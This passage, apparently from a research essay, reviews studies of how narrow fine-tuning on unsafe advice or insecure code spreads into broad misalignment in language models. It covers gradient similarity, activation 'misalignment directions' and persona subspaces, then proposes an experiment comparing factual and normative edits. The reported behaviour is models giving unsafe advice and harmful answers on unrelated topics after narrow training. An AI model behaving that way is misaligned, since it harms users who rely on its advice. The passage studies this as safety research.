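For unsafe advice, training only the first three layers can produce a steeper slope than training the whole model. In OLMo's transfer from medical advice to sports, the slope was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three layers.

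To compare rates as well as slopes, the researchers paired runs whose models gave unsafe advice about equally often on the training topic. Across all pairs, training the last layers instead of the first reduced unsafe advice on other topics by a median of 2 points. Among pairs whose models gave unsafe advice at least half the time on the training topic, the median reduction was 28 points, so the choice of layers matters mainly when the model has learned the behavior well. Steering Qwen2.5-14B at different layers didn't produce the same pattern.

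A developer should also use the same judge throughout. One way of grading 547,156 answers classified 25.4% of them as unsafe, while another classified 4.3% of the same answers as unsafe. The slope from medical advice to home repairs changed much less, ranging from about 0.56 to 0.70 under three grading procedures. So the slope may stay similar under a new judge even if the rates change.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested only unsafe advice and sycophancy, so it is unclear whether candor would follow a line like this. Even if it did, the line would show how far candor spreads across topics, but not whether the model also becomes less humble.

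### Measuring distance

In the worked example, the developer decides which probes are close to candor, but the model may represent these ideas differently. Researchers have tested several measures of distance that don't rely on the developer's judgment.

One method is gradient similarity, which predicted how factual edits spread. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied it to emergent misalignment in *Follow the Gradient*. They took a Qwen model and a Mistral model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then compared the gradients for these answers with those for 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code.

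In random pairs with one example of each kind, the insecure example was closer to the harmful answers 60.4% of the time in Qwen and 86.5% in Mistral, where chance would be 50%. This links the insecure code to harmful answers on very different subjects. But the models were already misaligned when the researchers measured the gradients, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the spread.

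The same paper has some evidence that gradients are useful before training. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a general training dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. One attack succeeded 37% of the time on a small Qwen model trained on the remaining data, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset. This shows that gradients can identify data that weaken safety, but not which norms will change.

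Here is how the main measures have done on norms:

| Measure of distance | Result on norms | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of written descriptions | Correlation of 0.05 with which trained values moved together, in Liu and colleagues' study | Almost no predictive power |
| Human value or trait structure | Correlation of 0.32 with spillover from demonstrations (Hunter and colleagues), and up to 0.51 with similarity between steering vectors (Abootorabi and colleagues) | Poor for traits with no human counterpart, and weaker after instruction training |
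| Gradient similarity | Linked insecure code to later harmful answers (Reddy and colleagues) | Measured in models that were already misaligned |
| Difference in activations | Average correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training data and harmful answers (Li, Dai and colleagues) | Hardly predicted the effects of rewording |
| Distance from the default persona | Correlation of 0.72 and 0.59 with how narrow a behavior stayed (Zhao and colleagues) | Compares contexts, not norms |

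These correlations aren't directly comparable, because the studies measured different outcomes and Li, Dai and colleagues averaged their scores in groups.

Vetter and colleagues provide another reason to doubt measures based on meaning. Fine-tuning models on human-written documents related to misaligned personas didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on instruction-response pairs generated from the same content did. The subject was the same, so the difference must come from the format or the wording.

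Human value structure may be more useful for sorting probes into broad groups than for making fine distinctions in rank. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, the positions of value directions inside a model fitted Schwartz's four groups fairly well ($R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7). Abootorabi and colleagues also tested a different theory, which divides morality into six foundations such as care, loyalty and purity. When they built vectors from contrasting answers, the vectors for foundations in the same family were more similar than those for foundations in different families, but only by 0.04 to 0.10.

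Developers should measure distance in activations from the actual training data, not from a general direction for bad behavior. Li, Dai and colleagues tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a "misalignment direction" from its activations. Removing the model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing a direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

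*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports, by contrast, that a small set of directions shared across unrelated subjects exists in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Keeping these directions out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to a model without that fine-tuning produced it. If many norms depend on such shared directions, a normative change could affect answers to questions that are nothing like the training data.

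That paper also found, in one model, that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics did more harm. Either account could explain this, since more topics would also put more questions close to the training data. The shared directions might determine what kind of behavior spreads, while distance from the data might affect how strongly it appears in the answer to each question.

If a developer trains candor under a particular system prompt, such as one for a writing tutor, the tutor persona's distance from the default persona would help predict whether candor stays confined to the tutor persona. Earlier training can change this distance, so the developer should measure it just before training candor. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins under its default prompt and then again under other prompts, the narrowness of the later training was 4.8 points, compared with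 63.5 without the earlier training.

For the candor example, the best-tested measures are activation distance for ranking questions and persona distance for ranking system prompts. A developer could use both to choose probes, then check whether the measured effects weaken with distance.

### A matched experiment on facts and norms

Existing studies can't show whether norms spread differently from facts, because researchers have tested the two with different models and methods. Qin and colleagues measured gradient similarity for single facts that they changed with weight edits, while Reddy and colleagues measured it in models trained on thousands of code examples.

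To compare the two fairly, researchers would make a factual change to one copy of a model and a normative change to another. The fact could be that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, and the norm that an assistant should be candid about a user's work. Both copies would train on the same number of synthetic documents, from the same generator and with the same mix of ordinary web text. A third copy would train on similar documents that state only facts and norms the model already accepts, to measure how much the training itself shifts the model.

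The two changes would also need to be equally strong. Implausible facts are harder to train into a model than plausible ones, so the researchers should choose a fact and a norm that are about equally unlikely under the original model. They could then train each copy until it gave the new answer to, say, 80% of direct questions that were not in its training data.

Each probe $i$ would have one answer that fits the change, $a_i$, and one that doesn't, $b_i$. If $P$ is the probability before training and $P'$ the probability afterward, the effect on that probe is

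$$\Delta_i = \ln\frac{P'(a_i)}{P'(b_i)} - \ln\frac{P(a_i)}{P(b_i)}$$

minus the same quantity for the third copy. If the odds of the fitting answer go from 1 to 9 to even, for example, the effect before this subtraction is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. This puts facts and norms on the same scale. For actions with tools, the researchers could use how often the model takes each action instead of the probability of an answer.

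Researchers would measure each probe's distance from the target in the original model and plot the effect against that distance, with one curve for the fact and one for the norm. If both kinds of change spread by closeness inside the model, the curves should fall similarly. If the norm works by changing the model's character, its curve should stay higher at long distances. For example, candor about essays should still affect how the model reports on its own work. If most of the spread is drift, both curves should be close to zero except near the target.

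The researchers should also separate probes that follow from the change from those that only resemble it. The training documents for the norm would have to give a reason for candor, because without one there is no agreed list of what follows. If, at the same distance, the probes that follow from the fact move more than those that only resemble it, but the norm's probes show no such gap, that would be good evidence that logical connections affect how facts spread more than how norms spread. Any one fact or norm could be unusual, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with perhaps ten of each.

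None of the studies described so far has made this comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues came closest. They trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. The scores roughly followed straight lines, as they had for unsafe advice, and training later layers again gave shallower slopes. The same model can therefore generalize a skill and a bad habit in similar ways, but learning to find answers in a passage differs from accepting a new fact.
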